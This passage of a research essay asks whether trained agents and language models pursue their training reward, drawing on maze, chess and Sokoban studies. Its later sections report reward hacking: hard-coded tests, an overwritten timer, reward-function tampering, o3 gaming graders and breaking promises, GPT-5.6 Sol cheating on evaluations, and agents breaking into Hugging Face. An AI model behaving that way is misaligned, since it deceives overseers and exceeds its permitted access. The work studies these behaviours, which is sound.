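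Two other experiments used mazes. In one, an agent trained with cheese in the top right corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. In the other, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, a count that excludes trials where it got stuck or had to pass through the line to reach the gem.

In the last experiment, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so nearly every key was worth collecting. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it also tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying.

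A short Markov reward can describe most of this behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) models the mistake as a reward for collecting keys as well as chests. Suppose the agent already holds a key, with a chest three steps to its left and a spare key two steps to its right. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 for each chest, going straight to the chest has a return of 0.81, while fetching the key first has a return of 0.53. If keys also give a reward of 1, fetching the key first has a return of 1.43, while going to the chest first and then the key has a return of 1.29. In levels with few keys and many chests, the two rewards lead to similar behaviour, so training does little to separate them.

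These experiments are good evidence that the agents had goals other than the training reward, but weak evidence against describing them with some other reward. Langosco and colleagues compared two kinds of failure in a small grid, using Orseau's test for distinguishing agents from devices. The test gave a probability above 99.9% that a policy that went to the goal's old position was goal-directed, and about 7% for a policy that had memorised a route and moved at random elsewhere.

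More varied training reduced the problem. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels made the agent much more likely to go to it. When *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment, an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere. The original failure therefore seems to come from ambiguity in the training levels, not from any limit on what a reward can express.

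### A maze network with competing influences

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied one of Langosco's maze networks in more detail. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five area at the top right of the maze. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese, sometimes to the top right and occasionally to neither.

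The researchers ran the network in 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 where the cheese was outside the training area and the agent had to choose between a path to the cheese and one to the corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model was right 82.4% of the time on mazes it hadn't seen. Its three inputs were the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the straight-line and walking distances from the decision point to the cheese.

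The model removes just over a third of the errors. This is evidence that the network's choices depend on context and aren't simply random. The remaining errors could be noise, since the network picks its moves at random according to the probabilities it calculates, and the researchers ran each maze only once. They could also come from features that the model leaves out. Running the same mazes many times would help separate these two explanations.

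The network was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even after the researchers accounted for walking distance. This result is the hardest to explain with a simple reward. If the cheese is ten steps away in two mazes, but just behind a wall in one of them, fixed rewards for the cheese and the corner give the cheese the same discounted value in both. A reward could include a term for straight-line distance, but it would then be less compact.

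Even so, the result doesn't rule out a Markov reward that expresses the behaviour. The network has no memory and chooses its move from an image of the whole maze, so the +1/−1 construction provides a Markov reward that makes its most likely move in every position strictly best. The choice between the corner and the cheese also varies with distance, as it would if the agent traded one off against the other, so the results don't suggest that either has strict priority.

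Mini and colleagues also looked for goals inside the network. About halfway through its layers, they found 11 channels, out of 128, whose activity marked the position of the cheese. They replaced this activity with a recording from another maze. The network's preferred move at the decision point changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, but not only, through the position of the cheese.

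The researchers could often redirect the agent, as if they had moved the cheese, by changing just one of 32,768 activations. This worked less well for places far from the usual route to the top right, and moving the cheese itself was more effective. They could also weaken the pull of the cheese by subtracting one pattern of activity, or strengthen the pull of the corner by adding another, and the two changes did not interfere with each other when combined.

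Changing an encoded location changes where the agent goes, which is the kind of evidence required to support the internal-goal reading. But the evidence points to at least two goals, whose influence depends on the maze. The researchers did not find a component that assigns values to the cheese and the corner and compares them.

### Training-compatible goals

The maze network became part of a dispute over how to predict trained agents' behaviour. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) built on earlier theorems that most reward functions give an agent an incentive to seek power, for instance by avoiding shutdown. To apply these theorems to trained agents, they considered the *training-compatible goal set*, which contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training is optimal. They assumed that training picks a goal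 from this set at random, and argued that the agent would then probably seek power in new situations.

Alex Turner, who supervised the maze study, objected that this assumption predicts the maze results very badly. Reward functions in the set only have to agree with the training reward in the training mazes, so in other mazes they could reward anything, such as reaching the bottom left square. If a new maze has 100 squares, each equally likely to have the highest reward, there is a 2% chance that the best destination is the cheese or the corner, yet the network usually heads for one of them.

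Before seeing the network in new mazes, Turner had predicted that it would tend to go to the top right and look for cheese more strongly once there. He reasoned that training builds motivations around things that regularly accompanied reward. He accepted that someone could nearly always find a reward function to fit the behaviour afterwards, but he didn't regard this as evidence that the network represents such a function and maximises it. He thought the interpretability results counted somewhat, though not decisively, against the network doing so.

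Another participant replied that a policy can be optimal for a reward without containing anything labelled "reward". He compared this to momentum, which physicists can use to predict how an object moves even if the object is labelled with the wrong momentum. On this view, the disagreement between the actor and the critic in CoinRun doesn't matter, because the reward that describes the actor need not match the critic's estimates. This is a good defence of the as-if reading, but it doesn't answer Turner's point about prediction, because a reward found after the behaviour wasn't used to predict it.

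Krakovna agreed that the set can't generally predict where a network will go in a new maze. She said the paper aimed to predict only a tendency to seek power, which many different goals would share. She used "represented goal" to mean something looser than an explicit reward function, and said the cheese channels might qualify. She asked Turner to define "motivations" more precisely, because his theory might itself describe a collection of parts that each have a utility function.

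Turner's objection is convincing against drawing a goal uniformly from all those that fit the training data, but weaker against fitted rewards in general. An observer who preferred rewards with short descriptions would have considered "reach the cheese" and "reach the top right" long before an arbitrary reward for the bottom left, and would have predicted the network's behaviour reasonably well.

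Turner's team suggested a reward that might explain some of the network's choices. Each turn, the agent would get more reward the closer it was to the top right, plus a fixed amount if it shared a square with the cheese. It would discount future reward and act as if reaching the cheese didn't end the game. The team doubted that such a reward would predict the choices well, but thought it deserved a fair test.

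### Transformers trained only from rewards

More recent evidence suggests that, in some settings, the training reward itself predicts a network's choices well. Wu, Wang and Yao (*What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, 2026) trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to identify a hidden target. At each step, the model can either state its answer or use a tool that gives imperfect evidence. Each tool carries a penalty, and the reward for a correct answer shrinks as the total penalty grows. The tools, penalties and starting probabilities change in every episode, so a fixed routine wouldn't work.

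Different rewards should lead to different behaviour. For example, suppose the target is A with probability 0.7 and B otherwise, a test is right 70% of the time, and each test reduces the final reward by 5%.

- Answering A immediately has an expected reward of 0.70.
- If the model tests once and then answers, it will be right 70% of the time, because a result pointing to B only makes A and B equally likely. The expected reward is 0.95 × 0.70 ≈ 0.67.
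- If it tests again only when the first result points to B, the expected reward is 0.95 × 0.49 + 0.95² × 0.294 ≈ 0.73.

A rule that looks one step ahead therefore answers immediately, while a full planner starts testing.

Wu and colleagues trained some models with a reward for the final outcome and others with a reward for immediate progress at each step. They also tried a step-by-step reward designed to leave the best policy for the final outcome unchanged. They then compared the models with several candidate rules in 4,096 situations, chosen because the rules disagreed there. The table gives the average distance between the probabilities that a model and a rule assign to actions, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

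| Training reward | Full planning | Two steps ahead | One step ahead | Reduce uncertainty | Fixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final outcome | 0.043 | 0.081 | 0.182 | 0.249 | 0.286 |
| Immediate progress | 0.219 | 0.174 | 0.047 | 0.138 | 0.275 |
| Progress, same best policy | 0.046 | 0.084 | 0.184 | 0.254 | 0.289 |

In cases without near-ties, the models' most likely action was the best one for their own reward 96.9% of the time for outcome-trained models and 95.7% of the time for models trained on immediate progress. The small remaining gaps could reflect noise or imperfect learning.

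Wu and colleagues also varied how much credit an action received for later progress. As this credit increased, the models' choices moved from the one-step rule towards full planning, crossing over when the credit discount was between 0.5 and 0.7. The actions that maximise the reward changed over the same range. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to one set of behaviour, because a change in the reward correctly predicted a change in the models' choices.

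In another test, the researchers increased the number of remaining tool uses from two to four without changing the evidence or the actions currently available. This change shifts a full planner's action probabilities by 0.204 on average, and it shifted those of the outcome-trained models by 0.187. It doesn't affect the exact optimum for the immediate-progress reward, and the action probabilities of models trained on that reward shifted by only 0.021.

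Differences in belief don't seem to explain these results. Probes recovered the probabilities of the possible targets about equally well from both kinds of model, so the models apparently drew similar conclusions from the evidence but used them differently. This addresses the difficulty Bellot and colleagues raised about agents' beliefs.

The study supports the predictive reading for these models, because their training reward predicts their behaviour. This is consistent with the CoinRun results, since Wu and colleagues randomised the features of each task, whereas the CoinRun designers deliberately kept the coin at the end of the level. The models trained on immediate progress aren't examples of goal misgeneralisation, because they did well on the reward they received. That reward favoured different actions than a reward for the final outcome would have.

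The evidence for the internal-goal reading is weaker. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison finds the closest rule on a list and doesn't identify the algorithm inside the model. A network could imitate full planning in these small tasks without evaluating future actions as a planner does.

The researchers repeated part of the experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small pretrained language model, and described the tools in ordinary language. The model's behaviour was closest to full planning after training on the final outcome, and closest to the one-step rule after training on immediate progress. Both results held when the researchers reworded the descriptions. When they shuffled the descriptions, the model's rewards fell sharply and its behaviour no longer resembled either rule, which suggests that it was using the descriptions' meaning.

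Stability under rewording matters because a preference that changes with the wording may be only a response to it. But this model had been trained on the task, could take only a fixed set of actions and was told how reliable each tool was, so its stability is weak evidence about whether a general-purpose assistant has consistent preferences across unrelated questions.

### Plans inside a Sokoban network

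Researchers have to look inside a network to show that it plans. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so thinking ahead helps. The network has a memory but no built-in planning procedure or model of the game.

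Simple probes could decode from the network's activity the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. Together, these directions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The network extended the routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes replaced a blocked route. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, its plans became more accurate.

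They then tested whether the plans affect behaviour, using 200 levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short route. The researchers altered the network's activity to mark the short route as unused and point the agent towards the long one. Depending on the layer they altered, the agent solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases. Similar changes to a box's route worked in 56% to 81% of cases. Random changes of the same size worked in only 4% to 34% of cases.

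This is strong evidence against explaining the agent as a collection of fixed responses to the current screen. It supports part of the internal-goal reading, because the network represents future actions and uses them to choose what to do now. However, the researchers changed the agent's route but not its goal, since the agent still pushed the boxes onto the targets. The experiment doesn't show how the network represents the value of pushing boxes onto targets, or whether the agent would still do it in a level where it conflicted with something else that training had rewarded.

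### A chess network that overrides its own solutions

Even when a network plans, its plan may not determine what it does. Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess program whose network can choose moves without an external search. Erik Jenner and colleagues found that the network represents future moves and uses them to choose the next one. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extended this work to longer sequences of moves and to alternative moves.

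Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move a chess network would play if it stopped at each layer. In many puzzles, it would have played the winning move if it had stopped at a middle layer, but its final output was a different move. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles. The correct solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of them, and in 68.3% the network played a quiet move instead.

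The network's ability to look ahead seemed to work normally. The researchers could still read future moves of the correct solution from its activity, and interfering with this information made the correct move less likely. But the later layers increasingly favoured safe positions. When the researchers altered the network's activity to make it less sensitive to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 more with the same change but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

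The network learns to match how often a search procedure visits each move. When the researchers ran that procedure on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move, so the training objective doesn't explain the mistakes. Such positions probably never came up in training, so a preference for safety that usually helps may have carried over to positions where it does harm.

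This result is best described as competition between several influences. The errors aren't just noise, because they lean towards safe moves and the researchers could reverse many of them by intervening on that tendency. Nor do they show that the network values safety more than winning, because a separate output that estimates the chance of winning rated the position after the correct move higher in 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles. As in CoinRun, the part that estimates value and the part that chooses moves disagree.

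An observer who found the look-ahead mechanism and assumed it controlled the network's choices would therefore predict the wrong move in these puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues point to similar results in language models, where later layers can override a correct answer because of false examples in the prompt or a tendency to agree with the user. Their own causal experiments used only one chess network and measured safety with scores from another chess program, which may not match the concepts the network uses.

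### Tests for patterns that no Markov reward can express

Most of these experiments test whether the agent has the intended goal or whether it plans. None was designed to test for the patterns described in the theorems, such as fixed limits on risk, strict priorities, attitudes to risk or dependence on history.

Wu and colleagues came closest to testing whether behaviour depends on history. They gave the model the same evidence in a different order, which leaves the probabilities of the possible targets unchanged. The model's action probabilities changed by only 0.014 after training on the final outcome and 0.016 after training on immediate progress. When only the order of evidence changes, therefore, history affects the model's behaviour almost entirely through the target probabilities. A state that records those probabilities and the remaining resources would be enough to describe that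 behaviour.

The same task doesn't test whether the models have learned a strict limit of their own. They stay within their budget because the environment removes any tool that would put them over it. To test for a learned limit, researchers would have to let the models exceed the budget and vary how much they could gain by doing so, as in the test of the foraging animal's risk budget.

Attitudes to risk would be hard to detect there too. Suppose a model maximised the expected square root of its reward. A correct answer after using tools with a total cost C earns δ^C, where δ is the discount for each unit of cost, and a wrong answer earns 0. The square root of δ^C is (√δ)^C, so this risk-averse model would behave exactly like one that maximised expected reward with a weaker discount for tool costs. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to offer rewards of different sizes with known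 probabilities.

The Sokoban network has a memory, so it would be a good subject for a further test of whether history affects an agent's choices. Researchers could bring it to the same arrangement of boxes by different routes and compare its next moves. If the moves differed consistently, they would still have to check whether the difference arose because one route gave the network more time to plan, which improves its plans.

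## Whether trained language models pursue reward itself

A maze or chess network presumably has no concept of a training signal, but a language model is trained on text about reinforcement learning before it undergoes reinforcement learning itself. It could therefore deliberately pursue its training reward, as the reward-signal reading claims. Language models often earn reward in ways their designers didn't intend. Some people take this as proof that reward has become the models' goal, but Alex Turner disputes that inference in *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*.

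### Gaming a task and pursuing the signal

Turner traces the confusion to the term "reward hacking", which covers two different things. *Specification gaming* means earning high training reward with a solution the designers did not intend, such as hard-coding the expected answers to automatic tests instead of writing the program. *Reward optimisation* means trying to raise the reward number for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the reward function so that it always returns the highest possible value. Turner thinks almost all the reward hacking people have seen in language models is specification gaming.

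A language model that hard-codes answers to tests may be doing so to get reward. It may also do so because similar shortcuts earned reward in training, or because training gave it the goal of passing tests. The behaviour therefore fits both the view that models pursue reward itself and the view that reward only shapes them.

Some cases are hard to classify. One commenter on Turner's post described a model that had to make a function run faster and overwrote the timer so that it showed zero seconds. Another suggested classifying such cases by where in the causal chain the model intervenes. Like the camera in Cohen's thought experiment, the timer is an input to the reward function, whose output then updates the model. On this account, overwriting the timer is specification gaming. But a model might tamper with an input in order to get a high output, so where it intervenes doesn't show whether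 it is pursuing reward.

A third commenter proposed an intermediate view of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI trained with a lot of RL. He thinks o3 wants to "solve the task", but that its idea of the task is closer to what earns reward than to what people intend. He doubts that it would short-circuit its reward if it could.

### Reward without the task, or the task without reward

Turner's test is the forced choice he used to define a reward optimiser in *Reward is not the optimization target*. For example, a programming model might have to choose between submitting a correct program that the grader (the automated process that scores its output) will fail and an empty file that the grader will pass. A reward optimiser reliably submits the empty file.

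On his website, TurnTrout, he lists what a published result would have to show to refute his prediction that ordinary RL won't produce such a system:

- The model chooses reward without the task more than 70% of the time, across diverse tasks.
- The behaviour emerges from standard RL, without instructions to maximise reward or training on examples of doing so.
- The model tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by deceiving the process that assigns it.

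The requirement for diverse tasks is reasonable, because a single choice may not reveal a main motive. Turner guessed in 2022 that most people would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure, but he doesn't think pleasure is most people's main motive. The third condition seems too strict. A model that always submitted the empty file because it expected a reward would fit Turner's definition of a reward optimiser, even if it never interfered with the grader. Turner says that reward optimisation includes such cases and that nobody knows how to test for them reliably.

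His second, stricter prediction accounts for the possibility that a reward optimiser is only acting out stereotypes about AI. Researchers could rule this out by repeating the result with a model that had never read about AI, or by showing that the result persists after they remove the stereotypes.

Reading a model's reasoning doesn't solve the problem. If a model writes that it should do something "to get higher reward", Turner sees four possible explanations:

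- It uses "reward" loosely to mean doing well.
- It imitates texts in which AI systems reason about reward.
- It wants reward as a means to some other goal.
- It values reward for its own sake.

A model's behaviour can depend on which of these explanations is true. If a faulty grader began to reward bad work, a model that had used the word "reward" loosely would keep doing good work. A model that wanted reward as a means to another goal would stop seeking it once it no longer served that goal.

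### Rewriting the reward function

In an early experiment, reported in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic gradually nudged the language model Claude towards modifying its own reward function. By Turner's count, Claude modified it in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

A model that mainly pursued reward, and understood that it could rewrite the function, should have rewritten it nearly every time. Turner's view predicts that models would rarely do so. The result favours his view for that model, and would even if the true count were several times higher. It is weaker evidence if Claude often failed to notice the opportunity or expected to be caught. It also provides little evidence about models that seek reward without tampering, or about later models trained with much more RL.

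### Reinforcing the reasoning as well as the answer

*Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (2025) tested whether a model could learn to hack from training in which no hack succeeded. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems, each with one incorrect test case. In one problem, a test expected the minimum of 10, 20 and 0 to be 20. A program could pass that test only by treating those inputs as a special case, which the researchers counted as a hack.

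The experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution, or it would get no reward. It hacked 28% of the time.
2. They generated ten answers to each problem, selected honest ones and removed any remaining hacks. This left 146 examples.
3. They removed the encouragement to hack from the prompts and fine-tuned the model to reproduce the honest examples, including the reasoning before each answer.
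4. They tested the model on new problems of the same kind.

The model hacked significantly more than before. When the researchers instead kept the original prompts in the training data, it hacked less.

The reasoning in the examples helps explain this. About half of the examples mentioned test cases, and 32% stated an intention to pass the tests. In the problem about the minimum, the model considered writing a special case before it wrote a correct program. Fine-tuning makes the whole text more likely, and its log-probability has two parts:

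log π(reasoning, answer | prompt) = log π(reasoning | prompt) + log π(answer | prompt, reasoning).

Training can therefore make a model consider hacking more often, even as it makes honest answers more likely after such thoughts. Suppose a model considers hacking in 10% of its attempts, and hacks in 50% of those and 2% of the others, for an overall rate of 6.8%. If training raises the first figure to 50% but lowers the other two to 30% and 1%, the overall rate rises to 15.5%. A model that already considers hacking in 90% of its attempts has less room for that first figure to rise. If it stays at 90% and the other two figures fall as before, the overall rate drops from 45.2% to 27.1%.

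The results for other models fit this pattern. Training on the same examples increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. In every model, training without the encouraging prompt led to more hacking than training with it.

Hacking increased even though every training example ended honestly. It should have fallen if only the rewarded outcomes mattered. The increase is consistent with the shaping view, and Turner, who suggested the idea behind the experiment, counts it as evidence for his view. However, the researchers used fine-tuning on selected examples, not RL. Policy-gradient training also reinforces the reasoning that leads to a rewarded answer, but developers don't normally change the prompt between generating an answer and training on it, as this experiment did. The researchers say this effect is almost certainly not why leading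 models hack today.

The experiment also doesn't show what changed inside the model. One commenter noted that an update can make the written reasoning more likely without reinforcing the internal computation that produced it. Another suggested training on the answers without the reasoning, which would show whether the written reasoning caused the increase in hacking. The model may have hacked more because it wanted reward, because it wanted to pass tests or because it had learned a habit, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

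A larger study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, from November 2025, by contrast rewarded actual hacks. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that this training led to misbehaviour on unrelated prompts, and that a prompt that made the hacks count as intended behaviour partly prevented this. The shaping view can explain why the context matters as well as the reward, because a model that cheats with permission may learn something different from one that cheats without it. A simple pursuit of reward doesn't explain why misbehaviour would spread to prompts where it earned nothing.

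### What o3 wrote about its graders

Researchers from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research examined how o3's reasoning changed during a stage of RL before any safety training. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya report that the model increasingly reasoned about how people or programs might score or monitor its work. The increase appeared in tests of both capability and alignment, even where the length of its reasoning stayed about the same. The model also searched more often for the program it assumed would grade it.

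The reward-signal reading predicts this trend, but so does the view that training reinforced a useful habit of working out what a task requires. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they couldn't read the motive for misaligned actions directly from the model's reasoning. They also ran some of the tests that MacDiarmid's group had used, but didn't find the kind of misbehaviour that group had reported. Successful reward hacking was very rare in this stage of training, which may explain the difference.

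Later training changed what the model wrote, but it is unclear how much it changed the motive. In a test that tempts the model to falsify records, reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9% of samples at the end of this stage to 2.7% in the released o3, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model might have learned to act well for good reasons, or it might have stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. In an impossible coding task, reasoning about oversight fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%.

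*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* comes closer to Turner's forced choice. The model is told whether to give an odd or an even number, but a hint indicates that the grader rewards the other kind. The late version of o3 followed the hint more often than the early version or the released model. It sometimes did so even when told that this would be misaligned, or that people would review its reasoning if it followed the hint. In some cases it decided that the threat of review was a bluff.

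This is better evidence for reward-seeking than a hard-coded test answer, because following the hint means disobeying an explicit instruction. But the model may have treated the hint as evidence of what the developers really wanted, especially since it considered many interpretations of the task in its reasoning. It also didn't tamper with the grader, so the result would not meet Turner's third condition.

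The motive in this experiment is hard to identify. One commenter argued that only a model that wanted reward on the current episode would exploit the hint so openly, because a model with a secret long-term goal would avoid revealing its misalignment. The post's author replied that o3 had not yet had any alignment training, so it had little reason to think that exploiting the hint would have bad consequences. A model with a long-term goal could also learn to seek reward routinely without thinking about that goal each time.

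### Changing what a model believes about its grader

To avoid relying on the model's stated reasons, Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed about its grader and measured whether its behaviour changed too. They fine-tuned two copies of the model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader rewarded a certain style of code while OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite style. The other copy's documents swapped the two styles.

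The test depends on the grader and the leadership having conflicting preferences. In an earlier version, the documents described only one authority's preference, and the models assumed that other authorities shared it. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a coding style and concluded that the leadership must favour it too.

The researchers checked the method on versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. The method usually identified the right authority. The exception was the model trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader in three of the four evaluations. The researchers attribute this partly to the original model's preference for the grader.

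They then applied the method to four versions of o3 from different points in the same stage of RL. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the later versions sided with the grader more strongly against users, leadership and European law. Their behaviour in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. The increase was clear in two of the four main evaluations and mixed in the other two.

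In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to complete its task. The table shows how often it broke this promise. In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference to the grader's.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
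|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.21 |

The log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)). For the late version, the difference in log-odds between the two beliefs is log(0.87/0.13) − log(0.09/0.91) ≈ 4.21, so the odds of breaking the promise are about 68 times higher under one belief than under the other. For the early version, they are about twice as high. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern.

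This result distinguishes reward-seeking from a collection of fixed habits. Both copies of the late model had the same RL training, so they would have behaved the same way if they were acting only on habits from that training. Instead, they adapted to new beliefs about what the grader wanted, including arbitrary preferences about code style.

This evidence doesn't distinguish the reward-signal reading from every version of the shaping view. Turner now accepts that RL could strengthen a language model's existing thoughts about reward, and the o3 results are what we would expect if it did. They also don't refute his prediction. In the style tests, the code could work either way, so the model could please the grader and still complete the task. The promise test forces a choice when the model believes that the grader rewards honesty, because the model can't both keep its promise and complete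 the task. The late version then broke its promise only 9% of the time, though the researchers suspect that the documents also made honesty more salient. Neither test measured whether the model tried to influence the reward signal itself, as Turner's third condition requires.

Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as sensitivity to beliefs about the grader, whether the model pursues approval for its own sake or as a means to another goal. They acknowledge that their evidence of an increase in reward-seeking comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks. An authority they didn't test might influence the model more than the grader does.

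They found more evidence that RL can strengthen this tendency in two open-weight models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks, where the models learned to alter the tests. On one style choice, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. A narrow habit of altering tests wouldn't explain this, because the invented documents never mentioned altering tests. Training on one kind of exploit seems to have made the models more responsive to graders in general.

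Some evidence also comes from Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5, cited by Højmark and colleagues, in which researchers identified an internal representation of the grader. When they weakened it, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. This suggests that the model uses the representation to choose its actions, as the internal-goal reading requires. But the same effect would appear if the model used the representation only to work out what the task is.

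### Cheating in evaluations

In June 2026, the nonprofit METR (2026) reported a higher rate of detected cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard set-up. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that the estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure but more than 270 hours if it counted as success. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that METR considered neither figure reliable.

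A model that pursues reward may cheat on an evaluation to get a high score, but so may a model that has learned to value passing tests or to repeat shortcuts that worked in training. The score in METR's evaluation was also not a training reward. If GPT-5.6 Sol understood this, its cheating would suggest that it cared about scores more generally or acted from habit, rather than that it wanted the signal that updates its parameters.

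A more serious incident followed in July, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on a six-day investigation at OpenAI's offices into why this happened. According to Greenblatt's summary for Redwood Research (2026), the agents spent days looking for ways to make the evaluation's scorer accept cheats. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that the agents apparently attacked Hugging Face to understand how the scorer worked.

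An attempt to deceive a scorer resembles Turner's third condition more closely than a hard-coded answer does, but it isn't clear evidence that the agents valued reward for its own sake. They might have wanted to succeed at the evaluation and seen the scorer as an obstacle, or continued a habit, rewarded in training, of investigating graders. Investigators could separate some of these explanations by giving similar agents tasks that are easy to solve honestly but whose honest solutions the scorer rejects. An agent that cares about the task should submit the honest solution anyway, while one that seeks the score should try to manipulate the scorer.

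### Reflexes and flexible pursuit

The essay *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* argues that much of the bad behaviour people see in everyday use comes from reflexes that training instilled, not from a flexible pursuit of reward. For instance, a Claude model may exaggerate how well it did a task. Users can easily get the model to acknowledge that they dislike this, but it is very hard to make it stop. A model trying to satisfy the user, or even a judge who cared about the user's satisfaction, should change its behaviour once it understood what the user wanted.

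A researcher behind the work on o3 replied that the evidence increasingly shows models adapting to what they believe graders want. The essay's author agreed that models do this in some settings, and cited Højmark and colleagues' results as important evidence. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how common flexible reward-seeking is outside training and evaluation.

The same model may reason about the grader when a coding task has visible tests, and fall back on habits that once earned reward when it is in an ordinary conversation. Højmark and colleagues likewise treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular range of situations. Someone who found reward-seeking in coding tests would need further evidence before using it to predict what the model does in conversation.

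### Can a Markov reward express the pursuit of reward?

If an agent maximised the expected discounted sum of its training reward, that reward would express its goal. The reward would be Markov as long as the state included everything the reward depends on. The theorems about inexpressible tasks would then be no objection to calling the agent a reward maximiser, even if the training reward failed to capture what its designers wanted.

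The choice of state still matters. Suppose an agent in the number task always follows the hint. If the observer's state includes only the instruction to give an odd number, the agent seems inconsistent, because it sometimes gives odd numbers and sometimes even ones. No Markov reward over that state makes both choices strictly best. If the state also includes the hint, a reward of 1 for the kind of number the hint specifies, and 0 otherwise, makes following the hint strictly best. For an agent that wanted to change the number stored in its reward log, the state would have to include the log.

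The agent's beliefs matter too. Højmark and colleagues' two copies preferred opposite styles of code, so no single reward for style could explain both. A reward of 1 for the grader's approval could explain both if the observer also knew what each copy believed the grader approved of. But when there is no grader, this reward gives no clear prediction unless the observer knows whether the model imagines one and what that grader would approve of.

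An agent could also care about its training reward without maximising the expected sum. Suppose it faces two tasks, and on each it can choose a safe answer that earns 1 or a risky one that earns 3 half the time and 0 otherwise. The risky answer earns 1.5 on average, so an agent that maximises the expected sum chooses it both times. An agent that wants a total of at least 3, and otherwise prefers to avoid risk, chooses the risky answer first. It then chooses the risky answer again if the first one failed, and the safe answer if the first one succeeded. If the state records only which task the agent is on, no Markov reward makes this behaviour strictly best. To describe the agent as maximising a Markov reward, the observer would have to add the reward earned so far to the state, and a language model may already have that information in its text.
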